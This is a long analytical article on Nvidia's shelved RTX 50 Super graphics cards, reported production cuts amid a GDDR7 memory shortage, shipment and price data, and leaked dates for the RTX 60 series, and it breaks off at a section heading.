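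VideoCardz then cited a source at one board partner who said that the company had already received RTX 50 Super graphics cards, and that Nvidia had put them on hold because of the price of 3-gigabyte chips. The partner had no new launch date, according to Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super GPUs reportedly on hold*.

The claim became stronger as other sites repeated it. Lilly (2026) wrote on 17 July, in *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners*, that the cards were allegedly past the prototype stage and had reached "one or more" partners. TweakTown wrote that completed cards were "sitting in warehouses". Club386 more cautiously concluded only that development had reached the prototype stage, which it thought made outright cancellation unlikely.

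TechRadar raised a more basic doubt. Nvidia normally sends its partners GPUs, not finished cards, so the source's "graphics cards" presumably meant chips. The RTX 5080 Super would use the same fully enabled GB203 chip as the RTX 5080, under a new part number. If so, the delivery would show that Nvidia had named and configured the product, but not that anyone had built a card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

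### The 24-gigabyte RTX 5080

The next round of rumours did not use the "Super" name. Silva's *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model*, which took the story from Wccftech, reported that MEGAsizeGPU said in October that Nvidia would introduce a 24-gigabyte RTX 5080 for high-end gamers as it moved the RTX 5090's chips to professional cards. The headline of *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production*, from Tom's Hardware, presented the card as a possible new gaming flagship.

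*NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 24GB May Replace 16GB Card Right After Christmas* (Lilly, 2026) reported on 30 October that, according to a post on an affiliate of Board Channels, the 24-gigabyte RTX 5080 would replace the 16-gigabyte card around CES in January 2027, once existing stock had cleared. This was a bolder plan than releasing a Super card, because every RTX 5080 that Nvidia's partners build would then need eight 3-gigabyte chips, whereas a Super version can sell in small numbers at a high price beside the cheaper original.

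Doubts followed within days. On 2 November, Lilly (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock* that board partners had received neither design materials nor test kits for the card. A day later, TechRadar's *The 'probability is extremely high'* reported that BenchLife believed Nvidia had delayed it. VideoCardz had again relayed the report. Nvidia could still have announced the card at CES, but without the kits its partners would have struggled to get it into shops that month.

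The missing kits are hard to reconcile with the July story, because a partner that held finished RTX 5080 Supers in July would surely have had design materials for a 24-gigabyte RTX 5080 by November. The two could be different products, though. The July delivery could also have consisted of bare GPUs, or of another model, since the outlets that repeated VideoCardz's account did not specify which one the partner had. On balance, the claim that finished cards were waiting in July looks doubtful, at least for the RTX 5080 Super.

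Reports of the cancellation came on 11 November, twelve days after Lilly had relayed the January launch date. Lilly (2026) wrote in *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* that Nvidia had scrapped the 24-gigabyte card because GDDR7 was too expensive and was bringing back the 16-gigabyte version. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super GPU is canned, rumor claims* traced the news to a Board Channels post that VideoCardz had highlighted. According to the post, Nvidia had told card makers in China that the January launch was off, without giving them a "clear subsequent launch schedule".

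The Board Channels network was the source of both the launch date and its cancellation. Nvidia may have changed its plans in those two weeks as memory prices rose, or the January date may have been wrong from the start and the second post corrected it. The report of missing kits favours the second explanation, because partners need time to design, test and build a card, and by early November they had not been able to start. The November post was still the most recent news about the card in early December 2026.

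### Delayed, shelved or cancelled

"Shelved" is the best word for the RTX 50 Super series as a whole, because Nvidia seems to have a usable design but has decided not to use it at current memory prices. "Delayed" fit best in the autumn of 2025, when leakers described a move from one quarter to another. It became misleading after December 2025, when Nvidia reportedly withdrew the old date and gave no new one. "Cancelled" needs evidence that Nvidia has ended the project, and only two leaks point that way. Other leakers contradicted the first, from Uniko's Hardware, within days in November 2025. The second, a Board Channels post of November 2026, describes a cancelled launch but also mentions the missing schedule, which would be odd if the product no longer existed.

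The RTX 5080 Super is the closest to being cancelled. The November post mentions only this model, assuming, as TechRadar does, that the 24-gigabyte RTX 5080 is the same card under another name. The reported return of the 16-gigabyte version also suggests that Nvidia expects to keep selling that version for some time. Nvidia could still make a surprise announcement at CES in January 2027, but cards going on sale that month would contradict BenchLife's November 2026 report of a delay.

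The last direct evidence on the RTX 5070 Ti Super is the July report that Nvidia had put it on hold, so it counts as shelved. Its prospects may be worse than the RTX 5080 Super's. It would need the same eight memory chips, but the RTX 5070 Ti launched at $250 less than the RTX 5080, and the Super version has no extra cores to help justify a higher price. Releasing it alone would also leave the RTX 5080 with less memory than a cheaper card. That would be awkward, but Nvidia has done it before, selling the RTX 3060 with 12 gigabytes while the RTX 3070 had 8.

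The same evidence indicates that the RTX 5070 Super is shelved, but it has the best case for a revival. It needs only six of the scarce chips and would have a few more cores than the RTX 5070, and Club386 thought mid-range buyers would benefit most from extra memory. However, at VideoCardz's July figures, the extra memory alone would cost about half the RTX 5070's launch price.

The evidence shows at most that Nvidia considered the 12-gigabyte RTX 5060, so none of the three words fits it. The card surfaced only in June 2026, with no fixed name, and no leaker has reported that Nvidia gave partners a date for it.

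## Cuts to production of the existing RTX 50 cards

Without the Super cards, Nvidia had only the existing RTX 50 cards to sell to gamers in 2026, and The Information reported that Nvidia was "slashing production" of those as well. In the text that Awesome Capital copied, this claim rests on one of the article's two sources. It is easier to check than the claim about the Super cards, because a large production cut must eventually reduce Nvidia's shipments of graphics chips, and a research firm estimates worldwide shipments every quarter.

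### The leaks about supply

PC Gamer thought the source's account made two rumours from late 2025 more credible: that Nvidia would cut gaming GPU production by up to 40%, and that it would stop supplying memory with its GPUs. More percentages for cuts appeared in 2026. They differ in region, period and starting point, so they can't be added together or ranked by size.

| Surfaced | Origin | Claim | Period | Baseline | Region |
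|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Unnamed | Nvidia stops supplying memory with its GPUs | Open-ended | None | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Board Channels | Supply 30–40% lower | First half of 2026 | First half of 2025 | Mainland China, possibly wider |
| January 2026 | MEGAsizeGPU | Supply to board partners 15–20% lower | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Board Channels | Three models make up about 75% of supply | First quarter of 2026 | Total RTX 50 supply | Apparently China |
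| Early 2026 | Board Channels | Supply about 30% lower | Unclear | A normal quarter | Mainland China |
| November 2026 | Board Channels | Supply 20–30% lower | November 2026 to January 2027 | Apparently the previous quarter | China |

It is unclear whether the reported 30–40% cut applies only to mainland China or to Nvidia's worldwide production. PCGamesN's *Nvidia will reportedly slash GeForce RTX GPU production by up to 40%* quoted a passage from the forum post about supply "in the mainland China market". eTeknix's *NVIDIA to Cut RTX 50 GPU Production by up to 40%* and heise online's *GeForce graphics cards* described a cut to Nvidia's production as a whole. If mainland China took a fifth of Nvidia's gaming cards, for example, a 30–40% cut there would lower the worldwide total by only 6–8%.

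According to the post, the cuts were meant to "better adapt to changes in the DIY market", meaning people who build their own PCs. PCGamesN noted that this sounds more like weak demand than a lack of memory. But BenchLife, citing graphics card makers, reported that Nvidia would first cut the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16-gigabyte version of the RTX 5060 Ti. Both choices make sense if memory is scarce. The RTX 5070 Ti needs as much memory as the more expensive RTX 5080. The 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti launched at $429, while the same memory would equip two 8-gigabyte versions at $379 each.

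The reported shift of 75% of RTX 50 supply to three models follows the same logic. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply To These Three RTX 50* (2026) names the 8-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti, the 8-gigabyte RTX 5060 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 5070. HotHardware had no access to Board Channels and took the 75% figure from VideoCardz. The longer extract in OC3D's *Nvidia focus 75% of its RTX 50 GPU supply* tells distributors "nationwide" to adjust their sales plans, which suggests the guidance was for China.

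The 75% is a share of supply, so the total could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The post gave no earlier share for the three models, and HotHardware pointed out that Nvidia and its partners sell more mainstream cards than expensive ones anyway. The shift could therefore have been large or quite small, although TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Pivots to 8GB RTX 5060 amid Memory Crunch* (2026) relayed reports of sharp cuts to the 16-gigabyte models.

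The two other figures from early 2026 are harder to use. TweakTown's *NVIDIA has reportedly cut GeForce RTX GPU supply by up to 20%* (2026) took its 15–20% figure from MEGAsizeGPU. Windows Report's *NVIDIA May Cut RTX 50 GPU Supply to China* took its figure, 30% below a "normal quarter", from VideoCardz's account of Board Channels. A "normal quarter" is a vague baseline, and probably a higher one than the first half of 2025, when the RTX 50 cards were just arriving.

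By autumn the leaks described more drastic cuts. In October Tom's Hardware reported on an unverified factory notice that Nvidia would make no more RTX 5090s. The notice also announced the 24-gigabyte RTX 5080 that Nvidia reportedly dropped within weeks, so its claim about the RTX 5090 calls for some caution too. The 20–30% cut surfaced on 25 November in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay*. The cut covers the last quarter of Nvidia's financial year, and the forum post mentions only China.

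### The RTX 5070 Ti in January 2026

In mid-January 2026 Hardware Unboxed, a YouTube channel that reviews PC parts, reported that Asus had described the RTX 5070 Ti as "end of life", meaning discontinued. Asus is one of Nvidia's largest board partners, so the channel had good reason to believe the claim.

Asus soon retracted the claim, saying that a public relations representative may have given some media "incomplete information". It said it had not discontinued the RTX 5070 Ti or the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti and had no plans to stop selling them. Mujtaba printed the full statement in *RTX 50 Series Supply Crisis Explained*. Nvidia also said it was still shipping every model.

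The retraction is better evidence for a production cut than the original claim was. Asus acknowledged that memory shortages had "temporarily affected production output and restocking cycles" for both cards. BenchLife had named the same two models a month earlier, but this time a named company was speaking on the record. HWCooling's *Nvidia to cut GPU production by 20%* (2026) concluded that the two cards were a low priority and in restricted supply, but still in production. This fits all the statements, since a company can truthfully say it ships every model while shipping very few of some. However, Asus gave no figure and spoke only for its own cards.

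Mujtaba reached a more reassuring conclusion after an industry source told him that Nvidia was not favouring any model or memory size, and that the RTX 5070 Ti sold out because it was popular and memory was in short supply for everyone. The source appears to have been close to Nvidia and may have wanted to calm buyers. The prices Mujtaba collected on 16 January fit the source's account rather poorly.

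### Prices in shops

| Card | VRAM | Launch price | Lowest price, Newegg | Lowest price, Amazon | Cheaper shop against launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $3,741 | $3,299 | +65% |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,459 | $1,299 | +30% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,039 | $829 | +11% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $529 | $449 | +5% |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $559 | $549 | 0% |
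| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $379 | $365 | $349 | −8% |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $299 | $259 | −13% |
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | $249 | $239 | $239 | −4% |

Every card with 16 gigabytes or more cost more than its launch price at both shops. Cards with less memory cost at most $10 more than at launch, and several cost less. The RTX 5090 is a poor test case because it had been hard to find at its official price since its release. The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti are a better comparison because they use the same GPU and differ mainly in memory. The 16-gigabyte version cost $50 more at launch, but by January the gap was $100 at Amazon and $164 at Newegg. A shortage of that version or the higher cost of its memory could have widened the gap, and the prices alone don't show which was responsible.

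Prices of cheaper cards also rose in the summer. In July Nvidia told its board partners that it was raising the price of the memory chip kits it supplies for its GPUs. Khan (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX 5060 Spikes $75 Overnight In China*, did not give the size of the increase, but reported that RTX 50 cards already cost 20–30% more than before the shortage, and that one Gigabyte RTX 5060 had risen by about $75 in China within days, to roughly $475. If the memory kit accounted for the whole rise, its price went up by about $9 per GB, but Gigabyte or the shop may have added to the increase. In the United States the RTX 5060 still sold for around $350, or 17% above its launch price.

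The July price increase also counts against the rumour that Nvidia had stopped supplying memory, because Nvidia can only raise the price of kits that it sells. Some partners may buy extra memory themselves, but Nvidia evidently still supplied some. Mujtaba's source had already denied the rumour in January and said that Nvidia was absorbing some of the higher memory costs. By July, Nvidia was passing on more of them.

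Prices had eased slightly before the November leak, according to WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026). In China, though, the board partner Colorful raised its distributor prices that month by about $420 for the RTX 5080 and nearly $500 for the RTX 5090 D V2, a version of the RTX 5090 for the Chinese market. *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (Faisal, 2026) cites those increases alongside an American listing for an RTX 5090 at more than $6,200. The listing is weak evidence, because one seller had asked $9,999 for the card in January. Colorful's increase is stronger evidence, because it is about what large buyers paid for 16 gigabytes of ordinary DDR5 in October. Unless graphics memory had become far more expensive than DDR5, Colorful was probably charging for scarcity as well as for memory.

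### Shipments of graphics cards

Jon Peddie Research, an American market research firm, estimates how many desktop graphics cards ship worldwide each quarter. Its 2026 figures look very different from the leaks.

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.2 million | 11.8 million | +28% |
| Second | 11.6 million | 12.5 million | +8% |
| Third | 12.0 million | 11.2 million | −7% |
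| Fourth | 11.9 million | not yet published | |

GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’25 AIB market report* (2025) and *JPR* (2025) give the estimates for the second and third quarters of 2025. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) gives those for the first and last quarters.

The industry shipped 24.3 million cards in the first half of 2026, 17% more than the 20.8 million it shipped in the first half of 2025. The second quarter was the best since early 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Nvidia had about 90% of the market, so it shipped nearly 22 million cards, more than all companies together had shipped a year earlier. A worldwide cut of 30–40% would have left Nvidia with 14.6 million at most, so the December leak was wrong if it was about worldwide supply.

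Shipments in the first half of 2026 were about 2% higher than in the second half of 2025. That is a fairer comparison than the first half of 2025, when Nvidia was replacing the RTX 40 cards and the new ones were scarce. There is no sign of a large cut, or of growth to match the demand.

Supply was limited even in the good quarters. *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* attributed the small first-quarter fall to higher prices, limited memory and supply chain problems. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* suggested that people had rushed to buy in the second quarter before prices rose further. The firm had expected a much worse year. *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* forecast that the market would shrink by almost 10% in 2026, which would now require shipments to fall below 5 million cards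 in the last three months of the year.

The third quarter was the first that looked like a production cut. Shipments fell by about 10% from the second quarter, whereas over the previous ten years they had typically risen by 13.6% at that time of year, according to Peddie's *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026). Nvidia's share slipped to roughly 89%, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*, so its own shipments fell from about 11.2 million to 10 million.

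*Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) lists tighter GPU supply as one of several causes of the decline. Prices had risen beyond what many people would pay, and others had bought early to avoid the increases. PC makers were keeping their stocks low, and no new cards tempted anyone to upgrade. The lack of new cards is partly a result of the decision to hold back the Super cards. Weak demand would have lowered shipments even if Nvidia had been willing to supply every card its partners ordered.

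The firm's data have problems. PC Gamer noted that the firm had added 400,000 cards to its estimate of AMD's shipments for the last quarter of 2025, which raised AMD's share from 5% to 8%. The firm's report on the first quarter of 2026 gives year-over-year growth as 28.3% in one place and 8.3% in another. The second-quarter report puts growth in shipments over the previous quarter at 10%, but its published totals give about 6%. Errors of this size could hide a 5% production cut, but probably not a 30% cut.

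### What each figure can test

Output, shipments, shop stock and revenue measure different stages of the supply chain. The chain starts at TSMC, which takes months to turn a silicon wafer into finished GPUs, and stock can build up or run down at every later stage.

The Information's source was talking about the number of RTX 50 chips that TSMC makes, which nobody outside the companies publishes. The closest available figure is shipments. According to the German site 3DCenter, quoted by PC Gamer, Jon Peddie Research counts deliveries to graphics card makers, which may have been stockpiling in early 2026 to get ahead of price rises. High shipments in those months therefore show that Nvidia was delivering the chips, but not that gamers were buying as many cards.

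Nvidia could have kept deliveries up for a while from its own stock after cutting production. To hide a 30% cut throughout the first half of 2026, it would have needed about 6.6 million spare GPUs and the memory to go with them. It could conceivably have had that many GPUs, but it is much less likely to have had enough GDDR7 for them during a memory shortage.

Empty shelves and high prices are weaker signs of a production cut, because high demand can cause both even when factories make as many cards as before. That seems to have happened in the second quarter, when prices and shipments rose together. Revenue is an even weaker sign, since it can grow while Nvidia sells fewer cards at higher prices.

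Shipments are also an imperfect measure of RTX 50 production. They leave out laptops, although RTX 50 production includes laptop chips. They include older cards such as the RTX 3050 and RTX 3060, which manufacturers were reportedly pushing on Chinese distributors in the autumn of 2026 as RTX 50 stocks ran low. They also count an RTX 5060 and an RTX 5090 as one card each. If Nvidia went from making 50 cards with 16 gigabytes and 50 with 8 to making 25 and 75, it would still ship 100 cards but need 17% less memory. Nvidia could therefore have sharply cut production of its 16-gigabyte cards, as the leaks and the January prices suggest, without reducing total shipments.

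### The size of the cut

The evidence suggests that Nvidia's worldwide desktop card shipments fell by about a tenth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Weaker demand caused some of that fall, so Nvidia's own cut, whether chosen or forced, was probably smaller. The data show no overall cut in the months just after The Information's article. "Slashing" may still have been a fair word for what the source saw, if that person was dealing with the 16-gigabyte cards, laptops or supply to China, or had seen a plan that Nvidia later softened.

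A cut of around 30% in mainland China is plausible. Several posts put it near that level, but they all come from one forum, Board Channels, and no published shipment count covers China separately. Asus's statement makes a cut to the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti in early 2026 close to certain, though its size is unknown.

The shipment estimate for the last quarter of 2026 will be a better test of the November leak. If Nvidia cut production by 20–30% worldwide, not only in China, its shipments should drop from about 10 million cards to between 7 and 8 million.

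## A year without a new gaming chip, and a later RTX 60 series

The Information reported that 2026 would be the first year in three decades without a new Nvidia gaming GPU. Anyone can check this against Nvidia's release dates, which go back to 1995, but the result depends on what counts as a new GPU.

### The empty year of 1996

Nvidia's first graphics chip, the NV1, went on sale in 1995. It drew scenes from curved surfaces, while most competing chips used triangles. Microsoft designed DirectX, its standard software interface for Windows games, around triangles, so few developers had a reason to support the NV1. Nvidia began a successor, the NV2, for a Sega games console, but abandoned it.

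Nvidia therefore released no gaming chip in 1996, and it was close to failure. It laid off half of its roughly 100 employees and put its remaining money into a triangle-based chip, the RIVA 128. When the chip came out in August 1997, Nvidia could pay its staff for about one more month.

Some lists date the RIVA 128 to April 1997, but this doesn't affect 1996, when Nvidia released no new gaming model. It then released at least one every calendar year from 1997 to 2025. If Nvidia releases none in 2026, it will be the first such year since 1996, 30 years earlier. TrendForce's "nearly three decades" is also correct if it refers to the 29 years of releases.

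### What counts as a new GPU

Nvidia usually sells one chip design in several models, as it does with the GB203 in the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti. A new model can therefore contain a chip that Nvidia has already sold for years.

If "new" means a chip that gamers could not buy before, the claim is wrong, because Nvidia released no new gaming chip in 2024 either. Its only notable gaming cards that year were the three RTX 40 Super models, which all used chips that first appeared in 2022 or early 2023.

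Ma and Liu's claim only makes sense if a new model on an old chip counts as a new GPU. If a new GPU had to have a new chip, the refresh they described would not have qualified either. The leaked RTX 5080 Super, for example, reuses the RTX 5080's chip.

Tom's Guide stretched the claim in the other direction, reporting that Nvidia had dropped plans for "any new graphics card releases in 2026" and was taking a year off from the gaming GPU market. But board partners had already shown new RTX 50 cards at CES that January, with existing GPUs under new coolers. Nvidia also kept selling cards, shipping roughly 32 million for desktops in the first nine months of the year, according to Jon Peddie Research's estimates.

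### What Nvidia offered gamers in 2026

The new desktop card that came closest to release was a version of the low-priced RTX 5050. Leaks in the spring described it as having 9 gigabytes of GDDR7, compared with 8 gigabytes of the older GDDR6 on the existing card. Khan (2026), in *NVIDIA Reportedly Kills RTX 5050 9 GB Before Launch*, listed its rumoured specifications as 2,560 cores on the GB206 chip, which Nvidia already used in the RTX 5060, and a 96-bit connection to three of the scarce 3-gigabyte memory chips.

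Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5050 9GB May Be Dead*, calculated that the card's memory bandwidth would be 336 gigabytes a second, about 5% more than the existing card's 320. The narrower memory connection would cancel out most of the benefit of the faster chips. Buyers would also have gained one gigabyte of memory.

On 26 June the leaker MEGAsizeGPU wrote that the card was probably "canceled. Or permanently delayed", and attributed this to Nvidia reissuing the 12-gigabyte RTX 3060 for the same buyers. A few days later, Lilly reported that board partners had heard nothing from Nvidia about the card. Khan thought it could still launch at the end of the year, but there was no sign of a launch by early December.

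The RTX 3060 went on sale in February 2021. It is two generations old, but it suits a shortage well because it uses GDDR6 and a GPU made by Samsung, so it needs neither GDDR7 nor TSMC's production capacity. The 9-gigabyte RTX 5050 would have been expensive to build by comparison. VideoCardz's sources said in July that a 3-gigabyte chip cost $60–70. At that price, the card's three memory chips alone would have cost $180–210, and the 8-gigabyte version launched at $249. Those chip prices are uncertain, but even half as much would have been a lot for a card at the bottom of the range.

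Nvidia's own events offered gamers little new hardware. NVIDIA's *GeForce at Gamescom 2026* (2026), a preview of its plans for the August games fair in Cologne, listed a livestream, game demos, trading cards and prizes of RTX 50 cards. It appeared two days before the livestream, so it doesn't rule out a surprise announcement of a new card. But Jon Peddie Research's report on the third quarter, which includes August, listed the lack of new cards as one reason for weak sales.

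RTX Spark, which Nvidia announced at Computex in 2026, is harder to classify. Nvidia describes the range on its website as "Slim laptops and small desktops with NVIDIA AI and RTX graphics". It leaves RTX Spark out of the site's menu of gaming products and lists the laptops separately from GeForce laptops, which it describes as for gamers and creators. One of the machines is Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a fanless developer computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, according to a headline beside Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 60 Series To Utilize Rubin GR20x GPU Family*. People will no doubt play games on RTX Spark machines, but Nvidia isn't selling them mainly for that, and nobody can buy the graphics chip to put in a desktop PC.

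Laptop GPUs raise a similar problem of definition. Nvidia can pair an existing Blackwell chip with a different amount of memory and sell it to laptop makers as a new model. A broad definition would count that as a new gaming GPU, although it contains no new chip and doesn't work in a desktop PC.

The table shows how the claim fares under each definition.

| What counts as new | Did Nvidia release one in 2026? | Any other empty year since 1997? | "First year in three decades" |
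|---|---|---|---|
| A gaming card with a chip not sold before | No | Yes, 2024 | Wrong |
| A new desktop gaming model, on any chip | No | No | Right so far |
| Any new PC product with Nvidia graphics, including laptops | Yes, if RTX Spark counts | No | Doubtful |
| Any card put on sale, including old models | Yes, the RTX 3060 12 GB | No | Wrong |

The second definition is the fairest because it fits both Ma and Liu's reasoning and what most PC gamers would understand by a new GPU. The claim held on that definition in early December 2026, with less than four weeks of the year left. It could easily have failed if Nvidia had gone ahead with the 9-gigabyte RTX 5050, a minor budget card that wouldn't have given most gamers anything they wanted.

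### From mass production to the shops

The only date Ma and Liu's article gave for the RTX 60 series was the end of 2027, when mass production was originally due to start. Outlets made very different guesses about how long the cards would then take to reach shops.

TSMC spends several months processing a wafer. Factories then cut it into chips, mount each chip on a base that connects it to the circuit board, and test it. Board partners then build and test the cards. They also have to build up stock and ship it worldwide before the launch, or the cards will sell out within minutes.

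In the industry, "mass production" may mean either the start of wafer processing or the stage when finished products leave the factory in volume. The cards would be about half a year from sale if the source meant wafer processing, but could be only a few weeks away if the source meant finished products.

The press used both intervals. Club386 guessed that the original plan meant a launch in January 2028, which allows only a few weeks between the start of production and launch. heise online allowed about half a year, expecting cards from the summer of 2028 if production began early that year. With that gap, even the original plan would have led to a launch around mid-2028.

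heise's summer date also assumes that production slipped by only a few weeks, from the end of one year to the start of the next. That is the smallest delay consistent with the article, and the real one could be much longer.

### The leaks about the RTX 60 launch

Nvidia has never announced a launch window for the RTX 60 series, as GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60-series graphics cards could be sidelined until 2028* noted. Most of the circulating dates come from two leakers, and both changed their minds during 2026.

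| Reported in 2026 | Origin | Claim about the RTX 60 series |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | kopite7kimi | Second half of 2027 |
| 5 February | The Information, from one source | Production first planned for the end of 2027, now later |
| 8 July | Moore's Law Is Dead, from one Nvidia source | Probably not in 2027 |
| 14–15 September | Moore's Law Is Dead | First half of 2027 |
| 21 September | kopite7kimi | 2028 |
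| 1 December | kopite7kimi | "Some schedules now", but no date |

The leaker Kopite7kimi's first posts came during CES, where Nvidia presented its Rubin design for AI. The posts, which KOCPC reproduced, said that a family of chips called GR20x was for gaming. A related chip, GR212, would go into an AI product called Rubin CPX and not into gaming cards. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 60 Series May Tap Rubin GPU Architecture But When?* described the reported use of Rubin for gaming as unsurprising because Nvidia has usually used one design at a time for both its business and gaming products.

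According to TechRadar's *Nvidia’s next-generation RTX 60 series GPUs rumored to be on track*, kopite7kimi gave the date, "2027H2", in reply to a user who asked whether the RTX 6090 would come out in 2028. Wccftech read this as a launch around late 2027. KOCPC warned that the memory shortage made a delay very likely.

Kopite7kimi's date is hard to reconcile with The Information's account a month later. If Nvidia had never planned to start production before the end of 2027, it could have launched the cards that year only at the very end, and only if "production" meant finished products. Kopite7kimi may have had an older plan, or may have meant the chips rather than the cards. One of the accounts could also be wrong.

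Moore's Law Is Dead contradicted itself more sharply in July, when the channel cited an Nvidia source who did not think the RTX 60 cards would arrive in 2027. Notebookcheck's *Opportunity AMD will potentially fumble* presented this as confirmation of a delay to 2028, with the RTX 50 Super cards filling the gap, although the source had only given an opinion.

In September the same channel said Nvidia was aiming for the first half of 2027 and the rumours of 2028 were false. WinFuture's *Nvidia plant Start der GeForce-RTX-60-Serie angeblich doch für H1/2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia had supposedly made this decision several months earlier and was keeping the series unusually secret. Even the channel's sources knew little beyond the launch window. Andreadis (2026), in *New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date*, reported the same window at almost the same time, so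 the two articles probably repeat the same rumour.

Secrecy could explain why the July source was out of date, if Nvidia had already made the decision by then. It would also explain why nobody can corroborate the September claim, which is a reason to be cautious about it. The original launch date in the story also looks wrong. According to WinFuture, the channel said Nvidia had first planned to launch the series in 2026 and moved it to leave more of TSMC's capacity for AI chips. A 2026 launch would have come less than two years after the RTX 50 cards, and The Information's source put even the start of production at the end of 2027.

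A launch by June 2027 would also leave very little time. If the cards reach shops half a year after volume production begins, TSMC would have to start making the chips by about the end of 2026. Board partners would need design information at around the same time, and many companies would then know about the cards. WinFuture pointed out that memory suppliers expected the DRAM market to be tighter in the first half of 2027 than ever before.

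Six days after WinFuture's article, kopite7kimi changed the date to 2028. "Unfortunately, GR20x is a product from 2028," the leaker wrote, adding that Nvidia had "postponed again". GamesRadar+ quoted the full post, in which the leaker also wrote "Lessons learned" and promised to share fewer updates until there was definite news. The leaker's willingness to correct the January date counts in favour of the new one, but the correction also shows that the leaker's dates reflect plans at the time and can become outdated.

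*Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) attributed the claim to one prominent leaker. TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026), published the same day, referred to several. *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren* (Niederste-Berg) cited an insider who expected no gaming versions of Rubin before 2028 and a possible RTX 6060 no earlier than 2029. The leakers and the insider may have separate contacts, but by September they could all have read the February coverage, which had 2028 in its headlines.

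In the latest posts, the leaker Kopite7kimi was more hopeful about Rubin gaming cards but gave no date. Kopite7kimi wrote that people could now be "optimistic" because there were "some schedules now", according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*. Hours later the leaker posted the digits 2, 3, 4 and 6. TechPowerUp guessed that they stood for four chips, GR202, GR203, GR204 and GR206. If so, the new series would have no direct successors to the chips in the RTX 5070 and RTX 5050, at least at first.

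That schedule is compatible with a 2028 launch, but TechPowerUp cautioned that the 2028 date came from the same leaker. If Nvidia was only settling its plans in late 2026, a launch in the first half of 2027 is even less plausible.

On this evidence, 2028 is the most likely year for the RTX 60 series. The leaker with the better record on Nvidia's chips and The Information's production date both point to it, and they draw on different kinds of sources. Late 2027 remains possible if Nvidia has brought its plans forward. The claim of a release in the first half of 2027 comes from one channel that had reported nearly the opposite ten weeks earlier.

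### The gap between generations

Nvidia's two-year schedule was already only approximate, though the press has described any launch in 2028 as a break with it. The table shows the time between the first card of one generation going on sale and the first card of the next. For the rumoured dates, it counts from 30 January 2025, when the RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 went on sale.

| Generation | First cards on sale | Months after the previous generation |
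|---|---|---|
| RTX 20 | 20 September 2018 | 28 |
| RTX 30 | 17 September 2020 | 24 |
| RTX 40 | 12 October 2022 | 25 |
| RTX 50 | 30 January 2025 | 28 |
| RTX 60, if in the first half of 2027 | Rumoured | 23–29 |
| RTX 60, if in the second half of 2027 | Rumoured | 29–35 |
| RTX 60, if at CES in January 2028 | Inferred by Club386 from the original plan | 35 |
| RTX 60, if in summer 2028 | Inferred by heise online from the delay | 40–43 |
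| RTX 60, if at any time in 2028 | Rumoured | 35–47 |

The past launch dates come from Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 GPUs could take close to 1,000 days*, which starts with the GTX 10 series of May 2016. The article counts the second half of 2027 from 1 June instead of 1 July, so its minimum wait of 853 days should be about 882, or 29 months.

The longest of the four past gaps, just under 28 months, came before the RTX 20 series. The wait for the RTX 60 series will be longer unless Nvidia launches it before the last days of May 2027. Even the hopeful January leak therefore implied a longer wait than any since 2016, and a launch in 2028 would exceed the record by at least seven months. In January, Club386 guessed that the launch would come in the last quarter of 2027, partly because Nvidia had launched its previous generations in the autumn or winter.

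Buyers of cheaper cards may wait longest, because Nvidia normally starts a generation with its expensive models. The RTX 5060 came out in May 2025, about 23 months after the RTX 4060. If the insider Niederste-Berg cited is right, the RTX 6060 will arrive at least 43 months after the RTX 5060.

These dates could still change depending on whether and when Nvidia releases the RTX 50 Super cards. The RTX 30 series came out 14 months after the first RTX 20 Super cards, and the RTX 50 series came out 12 months after the RTX 40 Super cards. If Nvidia released a refresh early in 2027 and kept to that spacing, the RTX 60 cards would come out in the first few months of 2028. If it never releases the refresh, it will have no refresh sales to protect, so that part of Ma and Liu's case for a later RTX 60 series would no longer apply. But the new cards would still need scarce memory.

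Competition could also push Nvidia to release the RTX 60 series sooner. Notebookcheck expected AMD to release gaming cards based on its next design, RDNA 5, in 2027, partly because new Xbox and PlayStation consoles due that year would use AMD's next generation of graphics. If those cards beat the RTX 50 series at a reasonable price, waiting until the middle of 2028 would hurt Nvidia more than it does now, when about nine in ten new graphics cards use its chips.

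## Why scarce memory went to AI chips

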